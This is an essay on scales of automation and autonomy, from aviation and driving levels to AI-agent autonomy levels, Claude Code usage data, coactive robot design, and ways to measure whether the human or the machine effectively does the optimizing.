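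Later American advice treats automation as a set of tools. *Recommendation 16-10* from ACT ARC, an FAA committee on airline training, repeats the criticism that policies had specified levels of automation instead of concentrating on managing the flight path. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is non-binding guidance, advises airlines to explain how pilots can combine the tools on each type of aircraft. It also counts the pilot flying as in control of the aircraft whether the automatic systems are on or off, which assigns responsibility but doesn't describe whether the pilot or the automation is moving the controls.

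### Europe's levels for AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has meanwhile developed a scale for AI, which it uses to decide how much evidence a manufacturer must provide about a system. Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper*, from March 2024, has six levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Authority of the person using it |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full |
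| 1B | Helps the person decide | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically, under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts, under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and the person can step in after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None |

The scale draws heavily on the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. The FAA's SMART system would be at level 1A if it only forecasts congestion, and at 1B if it recommends reroutes. But 1B covers both a program that offers twenty routes and one that offers a single route, while the ten-level list puts those two programs at different levels.

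In EASA's scheme, each system has a fixed level, which is the highest it can reach. EASA contrasts this with a scale of automation, on which a system can move up and down during a flight. An AI co-pilot that takes some decisions by itself in cruise but only gives advice during landing is at level 2B throughout. This makes sense for a regulator, because the manufacturer has to show that the system is safe at its most independent. But a pilot can't tell from the level what the system is doing at a given moment.

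EASA is still developing the scale. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for AI that processes information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision. Issue 03, which was open for comment until August 2026, extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person may be far away or absent. In response to the European Union's AI Act, EASA has also proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which would give a manufacturer's duties more legal weight than a concept paper does.

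### SAE J3016 and who is driving

The best-known levels are the ones for cars. SAE International, an engineering association that sets standards, first published J3016 in 2014 and revised it in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The standard has six levels:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback if the system can't continue | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Any |
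| 1. Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional automation | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4. High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5. Full automation | System | System | System | Anywhere a person could reasonably drive |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is Level 1. If the car also keeps itself in the middle of the lane, it is at Level 2. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone ready to take over, because it can bring itself to a safe stop, but it works only in certain places or weather. A Level 5 car divides the work in the same way but doesn't have those limits.

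Strictly, the levels describe driving features rather than whole cars, so the same car can offer Level 3 in slow motorway traffic and Level 2 everywhere else.

Automatic emergency braking has no SAE level of its own, because SAE counts a system as driving automation only if it does part of the driving on a sustained basis. Emergency braking steps in for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged, so a car that brakes very well for pedestrians can still be at Level 0. Jamieson and Skraaning wonder how well a scale can guide design and regulation if it leaves out systems that intervene in steering and braking. The exclusion seems reasonable if the purpose is to say who is driving, but it can mislead buyers who assume that a higher level means a safer car. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, points out that the SAE levels don't address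 safety.

### The dispute over Level 2

Walter Huang died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla replied that the accident could have happened only if he had not been paying attention to the road, despite several warnings. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, think this answer misses the point, because designers should have expected drivers not to pay attention. They argue roughly as follows:

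1. At Level 2, the car does the steering and controls the speed, and the driver gets the work that remains. She has to watch the road and the system, judge when to switch it off, and take over everything immediately if necessary.
2. People are bad at monitoring for long periods, as engineers have known since the 1951 report.
3. The driver often can't see what the system depends on, so she can't judge when to switch it off.
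4. A crash with an inattentive driver is therefore a foreseeable result of the design, and in law a designer can be liable for foreseeable harm.

They compare the driver to one member of a two-person team in which only her teammate has the instructions. She may have to finish the job at any moment without notice, and if the team fails, it is entirely her fault.

Vasta and Biondi combined studies of partly automated driving and found that drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, which supports the second step. The accident record that Canellas and Haga cite is weaker evidence. They count six fatal accidents with automated vehicles, five of them involving Teslas at Level 2, but don't compare these with the distance driven or with ordinary cars. Showing that Level 2 makes driving more dangerous would require that comparison, although their argument about liability doesn't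 depend on it.

SAE replies that J3016 classifies features and "imposes no requirements". This describes the standard correctly, since defining Level 2 does not oblige anyone to build a Level 2 car.

Regulators, however, have based rules on the levels. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, adopted them as its categories. According to Canellas and Haga, many states in 2020 allowed vehicles only up to Level 2 without formal regulation. California's 2018 regulations on autonomous vehicles covered Levels 3 to 5.

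The manufacturer also chooses the level, because J3016 bases it on what the manufacturer intends the feature to do, not on a measurement. Two cars with identical cameras and software could be at Level 2 and Level 3 because only the first car's manufacturer tells drivers to keep watching. Where stricter rules begin at Level 3, a manufacturer has a reason to call its system Level 2 and leave the watching to the driver.

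Kaber sees a further problem in raising automation one level at a time. Early systems handle common, minor hazards, so drivers get less practice but remain responsible for severe ones. If drivers lose their skill at moderate hazards before engineers can automate the response to them, neither the driver nor the car will handle those hazards well for a time. Kaber's version of Level 3, as EE World describes it, would involve the driver more in navigating, watching the surroundings and monitoring the system. That might preserve some skill, but it would also return to the driver much of the monitoring that Level 3 removes.

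### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as how far its developer has designed it to work without the user. They name each of their five levels after the user's role. To show how the levels differ, they imagine asking an agent, with the same model and tools at every level, to help a user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. The last column below adds a rough comparison with the ten levels of 1978.

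| User's role | What happens | Nearest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports when asked. | 2 to 5 |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the tasks and work in parallel, and the user can take over any of the agent's. | None |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which topics to explore. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over. | 5 for the plan, about 7 for much of the rest |
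| 4. Approver | The agent decides almost everything. It asks only for passwords and for approval of important actions. | 5 for those actions, 7 or 8 for the rest |
| 5. Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its activity log or shut it down. | 7 or 8 |

The two scales match badly because Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe a single decision, while an agent makes many decisions in one job. When the user is an approver, the agent is at one level on their scale when it logs in to a database and at another when it picks a dataset. The collaborator role has no equivalent on their scale because the user and the agent share the work. Feng and colleagues also have no level for the time-limited veto, although a developer could easily build such a veto.

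They mainly argue that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has separately from what it is able to do. For example, a very capable agent can ask permission before every step, while a program that can only use a calculator can run all day unsupervised.

The proposed test for measuring autonomy doesn't separate it so well from capability. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it fails, the evaluator lets a user give approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent reaches the target. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with advice. It is at level 5 if the target is 65%, level 4 if it is 80% and level 3 if it is 90%. The design does affect the result, because an agent that stops to ask permission can't continue alone. But an agent with the same design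 could also move up a level if it had a better model or easier tasks.

Feng and colleagues also want outside bodies to issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has adopted the five roles to classify companies' own agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. Such a classification can't rely on autonomy alone because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that can earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

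Other scales from the last few years measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several, including one that runs from a system that does a single automated task to a system that does every task without oversight. A program that sorts incoming mail for years without anyone checking it would be near the bottom of that scale and near the top of Feng and colleagues'. Scales can also use the same word for nearly opposite arrangements. The consultant at level 2 of the scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 is the AI, which helps when a person calls on it, while the consultant at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale is the user.

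*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels for software work, numbered from 0 to 4, based on how people and AI divide four kinds of authority. It matches each level to an approximate range of Sheridan and Verplank's levels, and a more precise match is probably impossible.

### How people use a coding agent

Anthropic has measured how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing software. At the time of the study, the agent asked for approval before each action by default. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more did so in over 40%.

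Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. Someone who reviews each action before it happens can refuse it and has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to stop it when it goes wrong. With experience, people seem to move from approving individual actions to supervising the agent as it works.

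Growing trust is one explanation, but The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, cautions that some users may always have wanted fewer requests and only later changed the default settings. People who dislike giving an agent so much freedom may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was steady, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that people could have let the earlier models run for longer. This supports Feng and colleagues' distinction between what an agent can do and what people let it do. But ability still matters. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that among Anthropic's staff, interventions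 fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the requests they do get, and suggests that reviewing has become a habit. The figure alone can't show this, because a careful user would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were harmless. To tell whether users review carefully, Anthropic would need to know what share of the harmful requests they refused.

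In 2026 the company made auto mode, which lets the agent work for longer without asking, the default on several of its plans. In the company's tests, auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure. The company also found that business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). The people who chose auto mode may have been more productive already, so it's unclear how much of that difference the setting caused.

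These figures make it hard to give Claude Code one level. When it asks before each action, it is close to level 5 of the ten. When it doesn't, it is closer to level 7, except that the user can still interrupt. The highest level, which EASA's method would assign, would fit only about a fifth of new users' sessions. A level based on the original default would be wrong for more than two fifths of the most experienced users' sessions, and it would have gone out of date when Anthropic changed the default, even if the model had stayed the same. A certificate would have to cover the permission settings as well as the agent, and either allow for the user changing them or prevent it.

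### Kaber's defence of levels

David Kaber, who had devised a ten-level scale with Endsley, defended the use of levels in 2018. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, who disagree with him, his two main reasons were that he finds levels "handy" and that he thinks designers should hesitate to discard them with no replacement available. He also took SAE's adoption of a scale as a sign that levels are useful in practice.

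Jamieson and Skraaning respond by citing the airlines and a 2014 workshop on automating oil and gas drilling. At the workshop, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger said his technical group had been reviewing levels of automation for five or six meetings. He then asked whether anybody in the room found them useful, and nobody said yes. One workshop can't represent all engineers, but some of these people had seriously tried to use the levels.

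In his 2019 slides, Kaber proposes a fairly modest use for levels of automation. Designers use them at the concept stage to identify feasible ways of dividing the functions and to predict the results. They then use other methods for the detailed design, and they test prototypes. A team planning a rerouting program could use a list of levels to ask whether the program should list routes, recommend one, or send one unless the controller objects. A list is useful for this even if its levels are in the wrong order. Predicting how controllers will perform at each level is much harder, and the experiments provide little guidance on expert operators.

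Levels could also serve as a common language, which is SAE's aim for J3016. This can work within one industry, and most car designers presumably know what Level 2 means, but it doesn't work across industries because the meaning changes. At Level 2 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer offers a full set of options; on SAE's, the car steers itself while the driver watches; on EASA's, the AI acts under a person's oversight; and on Feng and colleagues', the agent shares the work with its user. A designer who moves from cars to AI agents would do better to write "the program recommends a route and the controller sends it" than to give a number.

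## Designing for interdependence instead of dividing functions

Saying that "the program recommends a route and the controller sends it" assigns the work but leaves out what each party needs from the other. The controller needs to know roughly why the program recommended that route. The program needs confirmation that she has sent it, or it will keep planning around the old route. Some researchers think designers should identify these needs first and then divide the work to fit them.

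### Joint cognitive systems

In *Joint Cognitive Systems*, Hollnagel and Woods (2005) study the person and the machine as one unit. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* defines a cognitive system in this tradition as one that can control what it does and change its behaviour with experience. Most living things and some machines meet this definition. A person and a machine that control something together form a joint cognitive system, and the designer asks how the pair keeps control when conditions change. Lundberg, who studies episodes in which control may pass between people and machines, explains that the two are studied together because studying the parts in isolation won't reveal how the whole performs.

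Suppose a program updates its best route around a storm every minute, and an air traffic controller needs two minutes to agree a route with a pilot. The program's routes are excellent and the controller handles every clearance correctly, but each clearance is out of date by the time she finishes. Testing either alone would reveal no fault. A designer who watched them work together might make the program stop updating its proposal while she negotiates, which solves the problem without moving any function between them.

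Focusing on interdependence changes what a designer looks at, but it doesn't specify what to build. Sheridan had complained that nobody had defined human-machine cooperation in usable terms, and coactive design started from much the same complaint.

### Coactive design

In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues define interdependence as the relationships that parties rely on to manage their dependencies in a joint activity. Some dependencies are hard, meaning that one party can't do the work without the other. Others are soft, meaning that one party's help improves the work but isn't essential, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones mostly in how they handle soft dependencies.

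Meeting one dependency often creates another. A guide dog gives a blind person a way to navigate, but the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Designers therefore can't list all the dependencies at the start.

To support these relationships, a system needs enough of three properties:

- Observability: each party can find out what it needs to know about the other's state, the task and the surroundings.
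- Predictability: each party acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it.
- Directability: each party can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

All three apply in both directions, so the machine may also need to observe and direct the person. Too much information can be as harmful as too little.

A simple example is a robot that the engineer Terrence Fong built in 2001, which could avoid obstacles but couldn't always tell whether one was passable. When in doubt, it sent a picture to the operator's handheld device with a yes-or-no question, and decided for itself if no answer came in time. The picture provided observability, the answer provided directability, and the operator could predict that the robot would ask before driving on.

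### An interdependence table for a walking robot

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team operated a simulated humanoid robot, Atlas, over a network with a delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to walk to a hose, pick it up, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve.

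The analysis starts with an ordinary breakdown of the task. The designer lists the capacities that each part requires, such as knowledge, skills, senses or time. She then rates each party twice, once as the performer and once as a supporter of the other, using colours that mean different things in the two roles:

| Colour | As performer | As supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Can make the work more efficient |
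| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Can make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do some of it, but not enough | Must help, or it won't get done |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

For walking up to the hose, a shortened table might look like this:

| Capacity | Robot performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Red | Orange: marks its position | Green | Red |
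| Plan the footsteps | Yellow | Yellow: moves a bad step | Yellow | Yellow: warns of risky steps |
| Take the steps without falling | Yellow | Red | Red | Not possible |

The robot had no software for recognising the hose. The team decided that such software would never be as reliable as the operator, and worked on other things instead. The operator placed a virtual hose in a three-dimensional model of the scene, and the robot used the virtual hose's position to plan where to walk. These ratings change as the design develops. Before the robot had a video link, the operator, like the robot, would have been rated red for recognising the hose.

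Balance is the opposite case. With a half-second delay, the operator can do almost nothing to stop a fall, so the team worked hard to make the walking software reliable.

The next step is to trace the possible paths through the table. Only the middle row offers a choice. The robot can plan the footsteps alone or with the operator's corrections, and the operator can plan them alone or with the robot's warnings, so there are four paths. A designer can support more than one of them. The team let the robot walk more or less by itself on flat, open ground, while on difficult terrain the operator got more involved without a major change of mode.

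Each path has its own requirements. If the robot plans and the operator corrects:

- she must see the planned steps on a model of the ground before the robot takes them;
- she must know that the robot will step where the display shows, and when it will start;
- she must be able to pause the robot, move one step and let it continue.

The team's interface met most of these. It showed the footsteps on a laser map of the terrain and coloured them by how dangerous they seemed, according to the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017). In a later version, the operator could pause the robot, correct a misplaced footstep and resume without starting again.

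### What a level would tell the same designer

A designer who used the ten levels could choose among these descriptions:

- Level 3: the robot offers a few footstep plans and the operator picks one.
- Level 4: it offers one plan, which she may reject.
- Level 5: it walks the plan if she approves.
- Level 8: it walks without asking and tells her what it did if she asks.

None of the levels provides for the operator moving a single footstep. At level 5, she can only accept or refuse the whole plan, even if just one of its twenty steps is bad. At level 8, the designer has no reason to show the steps in advance. The levels also don't indicate that the operator can't help with balance, or that rubble and flat ground call for different arrangements.

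The table leaves open whether the robot may start walking without her approval, but a level of automation does specify this. Designers need to decide that too, so the two kinds of description could be useful together. The original 1978 table listed the human's and the computer's functions in separate columns, and it came somewhat closer to showing how one party's work depends on the other's.

In a 2012 report on autonomy in military systems, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, rejected levels of autonomy as a scientific basis for planning development. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* quotes the Board as finding them attractive but "unproductive" for this purpose. The report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to write about widespread misconceptions of autonomy in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*. The Board's verdict is an expert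 judgement about one use of levels, not an experimental result, but the Board was advising a very large buyer of such systems.

### The competition record

Twenty-six teams from eight countries competed in the Virtual Robotics Challenge. The team that used coactive design won with 52 points out of 60. The second team scored 39 and the ninth scored 23, so the winner's lead was almost as large as the gap between second and ninth. Better hardware can't explain the lead, because every team operated the same simulated robot.

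The winning robot still fell 12 times, and Johnson and colleagues attributed the score to the team's ability to recover. They first tried to automate grasping the hose by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back. This often failed because neither the robot nor the operator could check the grasp during playback. Playing the sequence one step at a time, with a preview of each movement, let the operator anticipate errors, but she still had to abandon the sequence and record a new one. In the final version, the sequence became a script in which she could change, repeat or skip any step. The team used 50 of these scripts over five runs of the hose task. Half ran without any intervention, and the team recovered from all eight that failed.

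Rarely used control options mattered. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen and the other 1% by controlling individual joints. Without joint control, the team would have failed three of the five runs.

These figures are good evidence that the operator's involvement helped this robot, but much weaker evidence for the method, because nobody had an equally skilled team build a system without it. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, where the team was based, also credits the team's success to software in which one tool could fail without causing the whole robot to fail.

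The team came second in both later rounds, which used real robots. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected reports from many of the competitors, including their own team. They found that the teams used autonomy in surprisingly similar ways, and that those with legged robots typically let the operator adjust footsteps. Most of these teams presumably chose this arrangement without using an interdependence table. Their similar choices support the arrangement but weaken the case that designers need the method to find it.

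Atkeson and colleagues also found that each of the top six teams had an operator error that caused a fall, a failed task, or a reset or long delay. They recommend interfaces with as few options as possible, ideally a big green button for go and a bigger red one for stop. Yet they report that operators wanted to control the robot at many levels of detail and switch quickly between them. Coactive design is better suited to providing that range of control than to minimizing options. In the final round, the Florida team had a second person watch for the main operator's mistakes, and the team reports that this can prevent many failures.

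Evidence from outside robotics is indirect. In *Teaming With Technology*, Jessica Johnson (2025) pooled 35 studies in which the division of work could change during operation, and compared changeable allocation with fixed automation or manual control. It improved task performance by a Hedges' g of about 0.35 and safety-related measures by 0.30, and reduced workload by 0.50. Trust tended to be healthier when the system showed what it was doing and people could quickly overrule it. These features resemble observability and directability, but none of the studies set out to compare systems designed for interdependence with other systems.

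### Choosing among the paths and testing the method

Critics can object that the method doesn't tell a designer what to automate. The table for the hose lists four ways to plan footsteps but doesn't mark any as best. Johnson and colleagues accept this, saying that the analysis identifies options and that choosing how to build them will probably remain more of an art than a science. The options also multiply, so ten capacities with four workable arrangements each give 4¹⁰ paths, or just over a million. The colours are judgements too, so somebody designing a new control room faces the shortage of data that Price described.

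A designer can benefit from the table without finding the best path. The Florida team used it to see where help was impossible and where automation wasn't worth the trouble, which mattered because they had only nine months to prepare. A designer who supports several paths can also leave the choice to the operator, who knows the conditions at the time. This works well for one person with one robot and half an hour for each attempt. But an air traffic controller with forty flights can't choose among four arrangements for each one, and every extra option takes time to build and learn.

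A more serious objection is that the method is hard to test, because when a system performs badly, its designer can always say afterwards that it wasn't observable enough. The lumberjack effect could be tested, and Jamieson and Skraaning looked for it and did not find it.

However, the individual ratings can be tested. If the operator makes footstep planning more reliable, the robot should fail more often on rubble when she cannot move a step, though perhaps not on flat ground. If the failure rate on rubble stays the same, the yellow rating was wrong. Testing the whole method would take several design teams working on the same robot, with only some of them using the table. This would be expensive, and a competition in which one team used the table is a poor substitute.

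### High automation with high human control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who wrote *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, admits to having once printed a single scale of automation in a textbook. His two separate axes, for automation and human control, give four combinations:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Playing the piano | A surgical robot that lets the surgeon make finer cuts |
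| Low human control | A mousetrap | An airbag |

Combining high automation with high human control, as a surgical robot does, is often the goal but not always. An airbag has to act before anyone could decide, and people play the piano partly for the satisfaction of doing it themselves. Shneiderman also warns against too much automation, as in the Boeing 737 MAX, and too much human control. To limit the danger of too much human control, aircraft prevent pilots from reversing the engines' thrust until a landing-gear sensor indicates that the plane is on the ground.

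The scheme is a useful corrective, but its axes have no units, so two designers could easily disagree about where to place a rerouting program that ranks every route and lets the controller redraw any of them. She has a lot of control if she uses these features and very little if she always accepts the top route. The interdependence table is more helpful here because it requires the designer to ask what the controller would need to see to redraw a route sensibly.

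Shneiderman nevertheless objects to coactive design by name. In his view, computers aren't teammates or partners, and thinking of them that way obscures human responsibility. Much of this dispute is about words, since both sides want people to be able to see what a machine is doing and change it. They differ more over whether the machine should direct the person. Johnson and colleagues explicitly allow this, while Shneiderman wants people to stay in charge. But he accepts the lock on reverse thrust, which can override the pilot, so he allows some direction by machines too.

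### Whether better AI needs more teamwork

Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, argue that the more intelligent a system is, the more it needs collaborative skills. One reason to believe this is that a more capable program does more work between its contacts with a person, so each has more to get wrong about the other. *The Case for Teamwork* (2019), a letter in AI Magazine from other researchers, welcomed the argument but denied that it was new or neglected, pointing to three decades of theories, computational models and experiments on teamwork.

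There is still little agreed mathematics of interdependence. *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams* (2025) offers a "quantum-like" model of how a team trades off different uses of its energy, and describes the model as one of the few mathematical models of interdependence, if not the only one. Lawless (2025), in *Interdependence Exposes the Limits of Classical Team Science*, reports similar work on teams of people, machines and AI in any combination.

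Companies also talk about teams of humans and machines. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?* quotes the head of AI at Wand Synthesis AI, who thinks planning for such teams is necessary to turn research prototypes into systems with real business value. The firm sells software for workforces that mix people and AI, so it has a commercial interest in that view.

*AutoAnalysis* found that human-AI pairs do worse on average than the better of the two alone, which is a problem for the claim that better AI needs more teamwork. Supporters of teaming can answer that many people in those experiments only received advice and had little way to see how the AI had reached it or to correct part of it. That may be right, but nobody seems to have sorted the experiments by how observable, predictable and directable the AI was.

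## Whether the schemes show who does the optimizing

Suppose a program drew up several routes, a controller sent one of them, and the flight got past the storm only five minutes late. We can use the Fitts list, the ten levels or the four stages to describe how the program and the controller divided this work. Whether any of these schemes also shows who did the optimizing depends on what a good answer must include.

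### What a map of the optimizing would need

A useful map would do the following:

- Name the criterion, the options and the selector. That means who decided what makes a route good, who produced the candidates and who picked one.
- Give the same answer when somebody describes the same work in different words.
- Predict what happens if one party changes. If a novice replaces the controller, or engineers rewrite the program's scoring, a reader of the map should be able to tell whether flights will start taking different routes.

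Optimization requires a criterion, a set of options and something that selects among them, so an account of who optimizes has to identify all three. The answer shouldn't change when only the wording does, because rewording changes nothing in the control room. The account should also cover what each repair would do, since people mostly want to know who optimizes so that they can fix something.

The Fitts list is a poor guide to who does the optimizing. Its eleven items compare human and machine abilities and don't mention criteria or options. Combined with the rule that a function goes to whichever is better at it, the list assigns functions, but the assignment depends on how the designer words them. A job described as "judging which route is best" goes to the human, whom the 1951 group credited with better judgement, while the same job described as "calculating the shortest route that stays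 20 miles from the storm" goes to the machine. The rule also predicts that a function will move to the machine once the machine gets better at it, but not how the move will affect the routes.

The ten levels come closest to showing who does each part of the optimizing, since they specify who finds the options, who narrows them down and who selects one, but they leave out who set the criterion. The level also depends on how the analyst describes the task. Suppose the program reduces 1,000 possible routes to three, and the controller picks one. The system is at level 3 if the task is choosing a route, but at about level 7 if the task is drawing up a shortlist, because the program does that without asking and then shows the controller the result. Sheridan and Verplank meant their levels for a single step, so a defender can reply that the analyst should choose the step first, but that choice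 then determines whether the program looks like an assistant or a decision-maker.

If the controller does nothing, the flight keeps its old route at level 5, and the program changes it at level 6. The levels support this one firm prediction, but they can't be used to predict what happens if she becomes careless or if the program's scoring gets worse.

The four stages give more detail about how information reaches the controller, but they combine generating options and selecting one, and none of them covers setting the criterion. An analyst can count the scoring of routes as analysis or as part of the decision, so the stage where the optimizing occurs depends on how the analyst describes the task. The model comes with predictions about workload and situation awareness, but Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that models of this type may not describe operators in complex systems,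 where people often behave differently from the predictions.

### Measuring optimization in bits

Fitts's group measured selection in bits but took no account of whether the selected route was any good. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, an essay on recognising intelligence by its results, adds a criterion. Given an order of preference, count the options at least as good as the one reached and compare them with the total:

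bits = −log₂(options at least as good as the one reached ÷ all options)

The best of eight routes scores 3 bits, the second best 2 and the worst 0. Each extra bit means half as many options are at least as good.

In an invented example at level 3, the program offers three routes and the controller picks one. There are 1,000 possible routes, ranked by delay without ties, and she always recognises the best of the three.

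- If the program shows the true best three, she picks the best route of all, and the pair scores log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits.
- If it shows three at random, the best of them ranks about 250th on average, and a route of that rank scores 2 bits. Averaging the bits instead of the ranks gives about 2.6, because a lucky draw scores so highly.

The level of automation is the same in both cases, and the controller does the same task equally well. Someone investigating the poor routes would have to examine how the program makes its shortlist, but knowing the level would give them no reason to do so.

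Splitting the credit within the good pair is harder because it requires knowing how well each would do alone. Suppose the controller alone finds the 50th-best route.

| Arrangement | Average bits |
|---|---|
| A random choice from all 1,000 routes | 1.44 |
| The controller alone | 4.32 |
| A random choice from the program's best three | 9.10 |
| The controller's choice from the program's best three | 9.97 |

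The pair beats a random choice by 8.53 bits. One way to divide this is to start from the random choice, add the program and then add the controller. Another is to add the controller first:

| | Program's credit | Controller's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Program counted first | 7.67 | 0.86 |
| Controller counted first | 5.64 | 2.89 |

The controller gets 34% of the credit when the controller comes first and 10% when the program does, although the people, the program and the routes are the same. The order matters because both the controller and the program can reject terrible routes, and whichever comes first gets the credit for that.

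Each figure is right for a different practical question. An airline that already employs the controller would gain 5.64 bits by buying the program. One that already has the program would gain 0.86 bits by hiring the controller, if it would otherwise pick from the shortlist at random. But if the program can also rank its three routes correctly, the airline could send the top one, and the controller would add nothing. Averaging each one's contribution over the two orders gives what economists call the Shapley value, which is 6.66 bits for the program and 1.87 for the controller. Averaging is also a convention, though it might be a fair way to split a bonus.

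*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) similarly defines an action's blameworthiness only relative to an alternative action, which somebody still has to choose.

*How to measure optimisation power* raises another problem with the measure, which is deciding what counts as a random try. Adding 9,000 absurd routes by way of Alaska to the 1,000 sensible ones would raise every sensible route's score by 3.3 bits without making any flight faster. The measure also shows how hard an option is to find, not how good it is. The scores would be the same whether the best route beat the 50th by ten seconds or by twenty minutes. Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to calculate exact figures for most real problems.

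The comparison between the two level-3 systems doesn't depend on exact figures, though. With 100 routes instead of 1,000, the scores would be about 6.6 and 2 bits, which is still a large difference between systems at the same level.

### The last word and the actual influence

The nominal selector is the party with the last word. The effective selector is the one whose information and preferences settle which option wins. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, by Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, offers a way to measure the difference. They give the human and the machine separate variables for the first three of the four stages and a single joint variable for the last, carrying out the action. They define the human's share of causal responsibility as:

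share = H(Z | M) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action the whole system takes, and M is everything the machine sensed, concluded and recommended. H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Sheridan used for tasks, and H(Z | M) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once M is known. The human's share is 0 if M fully predicts the action and 1 if M doesn't help predict it at all.

They apply this to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while a person decides whether to fire. Sensitivity here means how well the system and the person can each tell targets from non-targets.

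| Machine's sensitivity compared with the human's | Human's share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Almost 100% |
| Equal, and both poor | 60–80% |
| Equal, and both good | 40–60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

The person has the final say in every row, so she is the nominal selector throughout. Her share falls because a sensible person relies more on a machine that is better than she is. Her share is the same whether she must approve the machine's choice or can only veto it, because the model leaves out time pressure and she has the same information in both cases.

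These figures assume that the machine's settings match the human's view of how bad each kind of mistake is. If the two differ greatly, she rejects more of the machine's recommendations. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the human, her share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if their thresholds for firing differ by a factor of more than ten. A human whose priorities differ greatly from the machine's settings can therefore stay influential even when she is much worse at the task.

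Douer and Meyer also assume a perfectly rational person who knows how good the machine is and has separate information, in conditions that don't change. Real operators will often not fit these assumptions. Even a share measured from real behavior would show influence, not optimization. Suppose the program recommends a reroute for half of all flights, and the controller departs from its advice 5% of the time, whether or not it recommends a reroute. Her share is 29% whether those departures correct the program's mistakes or are random. If she did the opposite of every recommendation, her share would be zero, because the program's output would still predict everything she did.

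Asking the people involved doesn't settle who does the optimizing either. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible actions, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them available. The right action was always available until the last situation, where every action led to a crash. Afterwards, people who had only one available action felt less responsible than the rest. Those with two, four and six did not differ significantly.

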